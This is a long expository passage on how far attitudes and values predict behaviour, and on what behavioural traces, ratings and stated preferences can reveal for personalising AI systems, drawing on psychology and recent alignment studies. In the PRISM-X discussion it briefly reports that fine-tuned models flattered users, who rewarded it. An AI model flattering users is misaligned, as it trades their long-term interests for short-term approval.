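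So Wicker was too pessimistic about how well attitudes predict actions. Ajzen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between his review and later ones to the kind of attitude measured. The studies Wicker reviewed mostly used a broad attitude to predict one particular act, whereas later reviews also included studies that measured attitudes to the act itself.

### Matching the attitude to the act

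A woman's attitude to the environment is much broader than her attitude to taking the train to her sister's wedding next month. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility holds that an attitude and an act correlate strongly only if they match in action, target, context and time.

Kraus found eight experiments that varied how closely the attitude measured matched the behaviour and kept everything else constant. Attitudes to the specific act correlated with it at 0.54, while general attitudes correlated at only 0.13. In another study, women's attitudes during pregnancy to breastfeeding rather than bottle-feeding correlated at 0.67 with how they fed their babies in the first six weeks.

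This is a problem for inferring opinions from traces. A trace is usually very specific, such as a click on one advertisement one evening, while developers want to know about broad matters such as taxation or religion. They are therefore often in the same position as the researchers who found 0.13.

### Adding acts together

The other way to get a match is to measure behaviour as broadly as the attitude. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen used questionnaires to measure people's attitudes to religion and asked which of 100 religious acts they performed. The attitude scores typically predicted any single act poorly, but their correlations with the total across all 100 were between 0.61 and 0.71.

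The reason is that each act has many causes besides the attitude. One churchgoer gives money and another organises the picnic, depending on their income and free time, and these differences partly cancel out in the total. If each act has a correlation $r$ with the attitude, and any two acts have a correlation $\rho$ with each other, then the correlation between the attitude and the total of $n$ acts is

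$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Suppose each act has a correlation $r$ of 0.2 with the attitude. If the acts have nothing in common except the attitude, the correlation between any two of them, $\rho$, is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and the total of 100 acts has a correlation of 0.90 with the attitude. If the acts share other causes as well, so that $\rho$ is 0.09, the total of 100 acts has a correlation of 0.64 with the attitude, and adding more acts cannot raise it above 0.67. At $\rho$ = 0.25 the limit is 0.40.

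A platform's clicks probably resemble the last case. They share causes such as how much time a person has, how she uses her phone and what the platform shows her, and the effects of these causes don't cancel out across clicks. Ten acts of different kinds, from different parts of a person's life, can therefore be better evidence of her values than a thousand clicks on one app.

| What researchers compared | Correlation | Chance that someone above the median on one is above it on the other |
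|---|---|---|
| General attitude and one act (eight experiments) | 0.13 | 54% |
| Attitudes and behaviour of all kinds (88 studies) | 0.38 | 62% |
| Newly formed attitudes and later behaviour (128 conditions) | 0.51 | 67% |
| Attitude to an act and that act (the same eight experiments) | 0.54 | 68% |
| General attitude to religion and 100 religious acts | 0.61–0.71 | 71–75% |

Even going by the last row, an observer would be wrong about one person in four. That row may also overstate how closely actions follow attitudes, because the participants reported their own religious acts and may have wanted to appear consistent. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on self-reported behaviour. A later meta-analysis, *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, found that attitudes had a correlation of 0.57 with intentions but only 0.31 with self-reported behaviour. For behaviour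 that researchers measured directly, the estimate was 0.34, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero.

### Experience, stakes and an audience

People also act more consistently on attitudes they formed through their own experience. In a 1977 experiment by Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio, some participants tried five types of puzzle and others only saw solved examples. Everyone rated the puzzles and then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. For participants who had tried the puzzles, the ratings correlated at 0.51 and 0.54 with two measures of what they played. For the others, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.20. Fazio and Zanna (1978), in *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, found a similar difference and also studied confidence. The correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.68 for confident people with direct experience and 0.37 for unconfident people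 without it.

Fazio and Mark Zanna reviewed this research in 1981, and Ajzen and colleagues cite their review for the conclusion that attitudes from direct experience predict behaviour better than attitudes from second-hand information. Most people's views on immigration or monetary policy are largely second-hand, which implies that people's behaviour is often inconsistent with their attitudes. The review is therefore poor support for a general claim that people act on their opinions.

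The effect of direct experience is also less straightforward than the early experiments suggested. Across all of Glasman and Albarracín's data, the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was lower with direct experience (0.41) than without it (0.52). Many of the experiments used puzzles that didn't matter to participants, and trying a puzzle reveals both good and bad points, which makes attitudes towards it less stable. When Glasman and Albarracín controlled for such differences, experience did raise the correlation.

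Attitudes also predict actions better when people have more at stake. John Sivacek and William Crano asked students about a proposed exam that they might have to pass to graduate, then gave them chances to oppose it, for example by signing a petition. The correlations between attitude and single acts were 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students with the least to lose, and 0.60 to 0.74 among the third with the most to lose.

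Expecting an audience can greatly weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. In an experiment by Michael Leippe and Roger Elkin, students considered a proposed policy that would affect them. Their attitudes correlated at 0.74 with their later behaviour if they did not expect to discuss the issue with anyone, and at 0.08 if they did. Each group had only 28 students, but the result suggests an advantage of behavioural traces, since someone who browses alone is less likely to be adjusting her behaviour for an audience than someone who answers an interviewer or shares a post.

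Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes that people would not admit to by timing how quickly they sort words and faces, on the theory that reaction times are hard to fake. In a 2013 meta-analysis of research on race and ethnicity by Frederick Oswald and colleagues, these tests of implicit attitudes had an average correlation of 0.14 with behaviour, compared with 0.19 for ordinary questions. Implicit measures did better in some studies of blinking, eye contact and other behaviour that people hardly control, but so far they have been disappointing as a general replacement for asking people.

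Past behaviour is a good predictor of the same behaviour in future. In one study of exercise, people's attitudes, intentions and related beliefs explained 41% of the variation in how much they exercised six months later, and adding their past exercise raised this to 54%. A platform may therefore predict someone's next click accurately from their habits, without having learned anything about their values.

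### From attitudes to values

Values are broader than attitudes, so the principle of compatibility suggests they should predict single acts even less well. Most research on this uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which identifies ten basic values found across cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they did things that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Security, conformity, benevolence and achievement were only marginally related to it, and Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms are the reason. Nearly everyone is under pressure to help a friend, so helping a friend is weak evidence of unusual benevolence. Skydiving is better evidence that someone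 values stimulation, because people aren't expected to do it.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared declared values with choices in everyday dilemmas. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write ten responses to each, one for each of Schwartz's values. The dataset, VALACT-15K, presents four responses at a time. In one dilemma, a parent is upset that a three-year-old's father plans to take him to a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting, focusing on how much fun the boy will have, and appealing to family traditions.

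Forty-seven Americans completed a standard 40-item values questionnaire and then chose responses to about 110 dilemmas. Their average scores for the questionnaire's ten values correlated at 0.41 with how often they chose each value in the dilemmas. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap".

The figure is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests. It compares two average profiles of ten numbers each, so it does not show whether the participants who cared most about tradition chose the traditional response most often. With only ten values to compare, a correlation of 0.41 could easily arise by chance. The choices were also hypothetical, and when participants saw the same dilemma twice, they gave the same response only 69% of the time.

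Another reason to doubt that the choices measured values is that the participants' average choices in the dilemmas had a correlation of 0.99 with those of ten language models from American and Chinese companies. People and models may have the same values, but a more ordinary explanation is that some responses were better advice. For example, proposing a meeting is a sensible way to deal with the boy's father whatever a person values most.

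### Costly acts and stronger attitudes

An observer who has only a few acts per person needs a rule for turning them into a score. Counting is the simplest, but giving up a car seems to show more concern for the environment than recycling a newspaper. Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Johannes Hartig (2010), in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, use the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. Where an examiner has pupils of different ability and questions of different difficulty, Kaiser and colleagues have people with attitudes of different strength and acts of different cost. If $\theta$ is the strength of a person's attitude and $\delta$ is the difficulty of an act, then

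$$P(\text{she does it}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

This is the formula behind RLHF's reward models again, with the attitude and the difficulty in place of the two replies' scores. The researcher estimates the difficulties from how many people perform each act. With invented difficulties, the model gives these probabilities:

| Act | Difficulty $\delta$ | Weak attitude ($\theta$ = −1) | Strong attitude ($\theta$ = 1) |
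|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling newspapers | −2 | 73% | 95% |
| Taking a train instead of a flight | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Giving up a car | 2 | 5% | 27% |

Suppose an observer thinks a woman's attitude is equally likely to be weak or strong. If he sees her recycle, he should be 57% confident that it is strong, because most people recycle anyway. If he learns that she gave up her car, he should be 85% confident. Keeping her car would be only weak evidence that her attitude is weak, but if she doesn't even recycle, he should be 85% confident that it is.

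Much of the information therefore comes from easy things people don't do, which behavioural data often doesn't record. A shop's records show what a customer bought, but not whether she considered the alternatives or bought them elsewhere.

An estimate based on only a few acts is also very uncertain. If she did two of the three acts, the observer's best estimate of $\theta$ is 1.1, with a standard error of 1.5. That is too imprecise to distinguish her from someone who did only one, whose estimate is −1.1. With ten acts at each level of difficulty, the standard error falls to about 0.5.

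The model explains LaPiere's results in a way that Donald Campbell proposed in 1963. Refusing Chinese guests by letter is easier than turning away a polite couple at the desk, so a moderately prejudiced hotelier would do the first and not the second, just as a moderately good pupil answers the easy questions and misses the hard ones. He would be inconsistent only if he turned the couple away and then wrote that Chinese guests were welcome.

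The weak point is the assumption that an act is equally difficult for everyone. If the difficulty of giving up a car is 2 in the countryside but 0 in a city with a good metro, a city dweller with a weak attitude has a 27% chance of doing it, the same as a villager with a strong one. A model that used a single difficulty for both places would wrongly infer from this act that the two people have the same attitude. Difficulties may differ even more between cultures.

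### Positions from whom people follow

The Rasch model suits attitudes where a stronger attitude makes every act more likely. But someone who moves to the right politically becomes more likely to follow conservative politicians and less likely to follow socialists. For political positions, political scientists therefore use ideal-point models, which assume that people choose what is close to their own position.

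Pablo Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, applied the idea to Twitter. In his model, the chance that a user follows a political account is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta-\gamma(\theta-\phi)^2)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the user's position, $\phi$ is the account's position, $\alpha$ is the account's popularity, $\beta$ is the user's interest in politics, and $\gamma$ determines how much the distance between the two positions matters. The only input is a table of who follows whom, and the computer searches for the positions that make this table most probable.

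Like an act that requires sacrifice, an unusual follow is more informative than a common one. In a simple example, an account is at position 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and an observer thinks a user is equally likely to be at 1 or −1. If the account belongs to a president, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is 4, a user at 1 follows it with a probability of 98% and a user at −1 with a probability of 50%. After seeing the user follow it, the observer should be only 66% confident that the user is at 1. If the account belongs to an obscure member of Congress and $\alpha+\beta$ is 0, the probabilities are 50% and 2%, and the observer should be 97% confident.

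Barberá's estimates agreed well with politicians' voting records and with the party registration of Twitter users in Ohio. The method works partly because following a politician is a fairly direct political act. A journalist who follows all sides for work will look like a moderate, and the method cannot estimate a position for a user who follows no political accounts.

### Viewpoints from a handful of ratings

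Matrix factorisation drops the assumption that anyone knows what the acts are about. One well-known use is Community Notes, the system by which volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate how helpful each note is, and most of them rate only a tiny fraction of the notes. Stefan Wojcik, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022). The model predicts a rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

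$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first three terms are the average of all ratings, the rater's general leniency and the note's general helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint $f_u$ by the note's slant $f_n$, so it raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and the raters are all equally lenient, with viewpoints of 1 or −1. Nine raters with viewpoint 1 find a note helpful, and one with viewpoint −1 does not. The note's average rating is 0.9, but the model can fit every rating with a slant of 0.5 and no general helpfulness. A second note also averages 0.9, but equal numbers of raters from each side rated it, and both sides rated it about equally highly. Slant cannot explain these ratings, so the note's general helpfulness is 0.4, and Community Notes shows notes of this kind.

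The model has to estimate the viewpoints from the same ratings. It starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly, with a penalty on large values so that a few ratings don't produce extreme estimates. Suppose a new volunteer rates notes whose slants are 0.5 or −0.5, and always agrees with the raters whose viewpoint is 1. With a suitable penalty, the estimate of her viewpoint is 0.5 after one rating, 0.75 after three and 0.91 after ten. Ten ratings are enough because thousands of other people's ratings have already shown what divides them.

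The model has no information about what the division represents, though. Changing the signs of all the viewpoints and slants gives the same predictions, so the ratings can't show which end is the left. To find out, someone has to look at the notes or ask some of the raters. A single axis is also a crude summary of a person's values. A religious pacifist and a secular free-trader may end up at the same point on it for entirely different reasons.

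### Party, personality and values

Researchers who want to predict a trait usually ask some people about it and train a model to predict their answers from their behavioural data. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel made this approach famous in 2013 with the Facebook Likes of over 58,000 volunteers. Given a random Democrat and a random Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Under standard assumptions, that is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6. The correlations were lower for the five main personality traits, from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness to experience, and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

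In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (2019), Kyriaki Kalimeri and colleagues directly tested whether digital behaviour predicts values. They had web-browsing and smartphone records from 7,633 Americans who had also filled in questionnaires on Schwartz's values and on moral foundations, which are concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity. Their models predicted demographic attributes well, but moral foundations and values less well.

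Language models can estimate personality without being trained for the task. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for personality scores. The average correlation with the people's own questionnaire answers was 0.29. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but they are still limited to the information in the posts.

Language models can also label acts with values. In Huang and colleagues' study, four models picked the response that expressed a given value 89% of the time, close to the 91% that human experts achieved on a small sample. Models could therefore score behavioural traces for values much more cheaply. However, the test was probably easier than labelling everyday actions, because language models had written each response to express a particular value, and people don't do things like book a flight for that purpose.

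Values therefore appear to be harder to predict than party or personality, although these studies used different people and different traces. The browsing records that were poor evidence of values were good evidence of demographic attributes, so lack of data is probably not the main reason. Some acts, such as following a candidate, are specific to a party, and many people perform them precisely to show which side they are on. But hardly any act is specific to one value. Someone may give to charity out of benevolence, tradition or a wish for status, and two equally benevolent people may show it in completely different ways. Most people also claim to care about benevolence, which leaves only small differences for a model to detect.

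A model trained on such records can still do somewhat better than chance by inferring a person's age, sex and education from her browsing and assigning her the average values of that demographic group. Its predictions would then be wrong whenever her values differ from the group's average.

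## Studies that compare what people say with what they choose

If a person's browsing is poor evidence of her values, a developer could ask her what she wants, though she may describe herself inaccurately. Several recent studies have tested how reliable such descriptions are by collecting statements and choices from the same people. Most of them judge each kind of evidence by how well it predicts what a person will choose next.

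### Lotteries and written instructions

A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long layover, because she didn't think to rule that out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests whether an agent does better with a record of past choices than with instructions like hers.

In their experiment, 267 American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which offered cash prizes with known probabilities. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in future, and they could look back at their own choices while they wrote. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents. A random draw decided whether their bonus depended on one of their own choices or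 one made by an agent, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent given a person's first 13 choices predicted 74% of her later ones, and the agent given only her instructions predicted 71%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half a question out of 13. An agent given no information about her predicted 65%. A standard economic model, which describes each person's attitude to risk with one number and allows for random errors, did about as well as Claude when given the same choices, predicting 75%.

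Showing the agent two choices from the harder questions worked as well as giving it the instructions. Two choices from the easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, raised its accuracy only from 65% to 68%. Nearly everybody answers the easy questions the same way, so the answers reveal little about a person's preferences, just as recycling reveals little about concern for the environment. An experimenter can pick questions that divide people, but a platform's records contain whatever people happened to do.

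Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in describing their preferences. They had Claude write instructions for each person based on that person's first 13 choices. An agent that read only these instructions predicted 73% of the person's later choices, statistically indistinguishable from the 74%, so text could carry nearly all the useful information. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters and favoured words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and mentioned expected value more often. Better writing does not remove the need for choice data, though, because Claude based its instructions on people's choices. The result also depended on the model, since instructions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

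The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices helped most for people who departed from expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each prize by its probability. Suppose, with invented prizes, that someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If $u$ is the value she puts on a prize, and winning nothing is worth zero, then

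$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40), \quad \text{and so} \quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

She should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. Many people switch to the $40, which is one of a family of reversals named after the economist Maurice Allais. Participants had four opportunities to show such a reversal. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who showed reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still affect what they choose.

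Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. When one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistake was about the agents' accuracy. This is only weak evidence that people lack self-knowledge, because the agents' scores often differed by about one question, and predicting which agent will do better requires knowing how a language model processes a list of lotteries.

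### What the test favours

Later choices are a natural test of an agent, but they favour choice data over stated preferences. If a woman who gambles more than she would like tells the agent to play safe, then gambles again in the second round, an agent that copied her earlier choices scores higher than one that followed her instructions. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices diverge. Developers still have to decide what an agent should do in such cases, and current models differ. When agents had both a person's instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

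Lottery choices are also an unreliable measure of a lasting attitude to risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks had a reliability of 0.61, meaning that 61% of the differences between people were systematic and the rest was random error. For lotteries and similar tasks, the reliability was 0.25. The correlation between the two kinds of measure was about 0.1 or lower. An agent can therefore learn to predict a person's next lottery choice without learning whether she would describe herself as cautious or how she would behave outside the lotteries.

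Risk-taking is not a moral or political value either. Few people are ashamed of preferring a sure $30, so participants had little reason to misdescribe themselves. They might have more reason to do so on immigration or religion, which would make their statements worse evidence. But they might also have thought about these subjects for years and be able to explain their views much better than their taste in lotteries. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

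### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is larger and comes closer to how developers align language models. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, although the sample leans white, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English. Participants first used sliders to show how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on, then had up to six or seven conversations, some of them about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100.

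These ratings are annotation, since people gave them on request. Kirk and colleagues call them "contextual" rather than "revealed" preferences, because economists use "revealed preference" for what they infer from choices under particular assumptions. PRISM compares two things people say, a general statement of priorities and a judgement of a particular answer. That comparison matters for behavioural data too, because clicks and purchases are also reactions to particular things.

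Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 of the participants. They compared answers to the same message and controlled for which model wrote each one. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, even though PRISM's organisers had told the models to stay within 50 words. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered them by 2.1. The survey had not asked about any of these features.

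Whether people rewarded what they had called important depended on how Chen and colleagues measured it. They tried three methods:

- **A feature of the text**, such as how many numbers and capitalised words an answer contains, as a sign that it is factual.
- **A weighted mix of 12 features**, with weights chosen to predict how factual people find an answer.
- **Other people's perceptions**, meaning how factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer.

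When an attribute was measured with a single text feature, people who gave it higher priority did not detectably reward it more. When it was measured with the mix, people whose priority was one standard deviation higher gave 0.4 extra rating points for each standard deviation of the attribute. When it was measured with other people's perceptions, they gave 0.9 extra points. This last effect was specific to the attribute, since it averaged close to zero when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and perceptions, for example by pairing the importance of one attribute with a model's reputation for another. But 0.9 points is small on a 100-point scale, where the best and worst answers to one message were typically 52 points apart.

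Concrete comments predicted the effect of length better than sliders did. After each conversation, people could write what they would have liked to be different. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The relative priorities people gave the seven attributes on the sliders showed no such link.

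Chen and colleagues found that personal information did little to improve predictions of which of two answers a person had rated higher. A model that pooled everybody's ratings and used no information about the individual was right 65.8% of the time. The researchers then tried adding the person's priorities, reasons, written comments, demographic details or ratings in other conversations, one at a time. The largest gain was 0.13 percentage points, and demographic details made predictions slightly worse. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, gained 1.11 points.

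### Training a model on one person's ratings

Predicting old ratings is an indirect test of personalisation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama, Meta's open model. The second was fine-tuned on everybody's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's ratings. The fourth received a written description of the person and no extra training.

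| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from other people's ratings. The personal code added 3.3 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant difference. After a longer conversation, people were no more likely to rank the personalised model first than the pooled one, though on average they rated it 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model.

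The poor result for written descriptions is inconclusive evidence against relying on people's statements. Some of the descriptions contained only demographic details, while others also summarised the person's ratings. The models were small, the researchers had not refined the prompts, and the answers were shorter than those from the other models. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, most of the penalty disappeared. People's statements were also still current, since 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

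*PRISM-X* also recorded something closer to a behavioural trace. Participants could write to the four models in any order and for as long as they liked, and the study tracked which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The top model on these signals matched the one people explicitly preferred only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. By contrast, people's ratings and the price they said they would pay agreed 72% of the time. Changing tastes cannot explain the mismatch, because the same people used the same models within the same hour. It might instead reflect curiosity or a need to correct a model that had misunderstood.

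Explicit ratings are also biased. The fine-tuned models flattered users more and behaved more like friends, and people rated answers with these traits more highly. Kirk and colleagues worry that such answers please people in a short test but serve them badly over months. People who would not endorse being flattered may still reward flattery in both their clicks and their ratings.

### Sixty readers

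Stated preferences are harder to use for fiction, because readers may struggle to say what they like about a passage. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more than chance. A model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The researchers conclude that stated tastes were of limited use.

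The 75.8% accuracy is probably much too high. Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the version that scored best on the test. Someone who guessed at random on ten separate ten-question tests and reported only the best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training produce similar models, so the real inflation is smaller than in this example, but nobody can tell how well the model would do on a fair test. A simpler model that learned from 90 of a reader's choices, without any selection on the test, was right about 62% of the time. That is about as accurate as a language model that read only the reader's survey answers and demographic details, which was right 61% of the time.

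### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues give four possible explanations for a weak link between priorities and ratings: people lack insight into themselves, the measures don't match, averaging distorts the comparison, and preferences change with the context. All four may be partly true.

The best evidence for poor insight comes from Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. Fifty people compared invented emails and chose which they would rather have an AI draft. On average they ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but it had no overall effect on their choices. Those depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write. A rule that weighted the considerations as people ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly worse than equal weights (58.9%), and a rule based on behaviour predicted 61.3%.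 Urgency came up in about 20% of the reasons people gave as they chose, but 66% of people mentioned it when they looked back at the end. They seem to have reported a sensible theory of when help is useful. Effort came a close second in their rankings (2.18 on average, against 2.06 for urgency), so they were wrong about urgency but roughly right about effort, and Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences.

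People may know what they prefer but be unable to put it into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million judgements that people had made for their own purposes, such as upvotes, prizes and decisions to publish. They compared a model trained on the texts with one given only scores on criteria that a language model could express in words. These criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The judgements reflect tastes shared by a community, and one reader's taste may be easier or harder to describe. Still, the result suggests that a questionnaire will miss more of people's preferences about stories than about lotteries, however well they know themselves.

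Mismatched measures probably explain much of what Chen and colleagues found. Most of their text features were poor measures of the attributes. For example, the number of figures and names in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual people found it, whereas length was related. As the principle of compatibility would suggest, general priorities correlated with general impressions of a model, and requests for shorter answers correlated with the effect of length. People who asked for brevity therefore had some insight into their own preferences, which counts against a general lack of insight.

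Other people's perceptions of a model may have matched people's priorities better than text features did because they were more reliable, not because they were the right kind of measure. The perceptions combine many ratings, so random errors largely cancel out, while the mix of text features predicted perceptions poorly. An experiment could separate these two explanations by using equally reliable measures of both kinds, which the PRISM data doesn't provide.

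Context also matters. Length counted for more when people wrote long messages or discussed controversial subjects, and the weight of most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. News readers' clicks show a similar pattern. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 readers with what they clicked. The stated interests included a reader's most-clicked category 77% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the interests among readers, but they overlapped little with the full range of categories each person read. People can be right about their main interest and still click on many other things for reasons that depend on the day.

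### What a few choices can support

The four prediction tests give a rough idea of how much personal information helps prediction. Their tasks differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and task | No personal information | Best use of statements | Best use of choices or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang: lotteries | 65% | 71% | 74% |
| Lai and colleagues: emails to delegate | 58.9% | 57.7% | 61.3% |
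| Chung and colleagues: passages of fiction (simpler models) | 50% (guessing) | 61% | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues: chatbot answers | 65.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |

Choices never do much better than statements. In the last row, which is closest to aligning a chatbot, choices add the least, and statements add almost nothing either. Yet people in that row do differ. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people put on answer length has an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, on a common scale. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers.

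The data are too sparse to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation about this low is expected with about three conversations per half, even when the differences between people are real. For length, the expected correlation was 0.044. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test, raising the reliability to 0.5 would take about 65 conversations per person, and a typical participant had six. Two lottery choices were much more informative because the experimenters designed them to differ in one main respect, whereas two chatbot answers differ in dozens of ways at once.

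Sparse data about one person can therefore support a narrow estimate if the choices were designed for it, or a setting the person has asked for, such as shorter answers, but not a profile of their values. The same data is far more informative when pooled across people. Across nearly 8,000 conversations, the average effect of length was 5.6 points, with a margin of error of only about 0.6 points.

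## Learning a group's values from how its members play

Records of one person's behaviour may be too sparse to reveal her values, but researchers can pool a group's behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a video game, to test whether an AI agent could learn a culture's values by watching people, as children do, without anyone stating them.

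### An onion for the other chef

The researchers recruited 300 American adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected Latino participants to be more altruistic, because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more concerned with the group and White Americans as more individualistic.

Each participant played three one-minute rounds of a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial game about cooking under time pressure. A player put three onions in a pot, collected the soup in a bowl and delivered it for 10 points. A second chef, in the kitchen next door, had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants did not know that a computer controlled this chef. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge between the two kitchens empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion on the bridge, but this left less time to make their own soup.

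In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times if the groups did not differ. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen. The computer's chef left onions on the bridge for a random half of them and never did so for the others. Everyone returned to the better kitchen for the third round.

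### From play to a reward function

The researchers trained their agents only on first-round play. They split it into 2,958 short sequences, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her pot or on the bridge. They described every moment with 18 numbers, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef was holding an onion. The reward function was a small neural network that turned these numbers into a single score.

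To fit it, the researchers used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that works by repeated correction:

1. Start with a random reward function.
2. Train an agent by trial and error to earn as much of that reward as it can.
3. Compare how often the agent and the human players were in each situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations where the people spent more time than the agent, and lower it where they spent less.
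5. Repeat until the agent moves around the kitchen much as the people did.

The researchers fitted one reward function to the Latino participants' play and another to the White participants'. For comparison, they fitted a third only to sequences that ended at the bridge and a fourth only to those that ended at the pot. Both groups' functions gave a high reward for onions in one's own pot. The function fitted to Latino participants' play gave a higher reward than the White participants' function for an onion on the bridge and for the other chef having an onion.

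The researchers summarised each function with a sharing ratio:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step when taking an onion to the bridge}}{\text{average reward per step when taking it to the pot}}$$

They first rescaled the rewards to a common range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps to the bridge earn 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, an average of 0.5, and the steps to the pot earn 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.8. Dividing the first average by the second gives a ratio of about 0.63. The ratio measures how rewarding sharing is under the fitted function, not how many onions players gave away. The function trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino function, the White function and the one trained only on cooking.

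### New kitchens and a question of money

A reward function is more useful than a copy of people's movements if it still works when the surroundings change. Oliveira and colleagues therefore applied the same functions, without further training, to six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino function had a higher sharing ratio than the White one in all six. But the participants had played only in the original kitchen, so it is unknown whether they would have behaved as the functions predict in the new ones.

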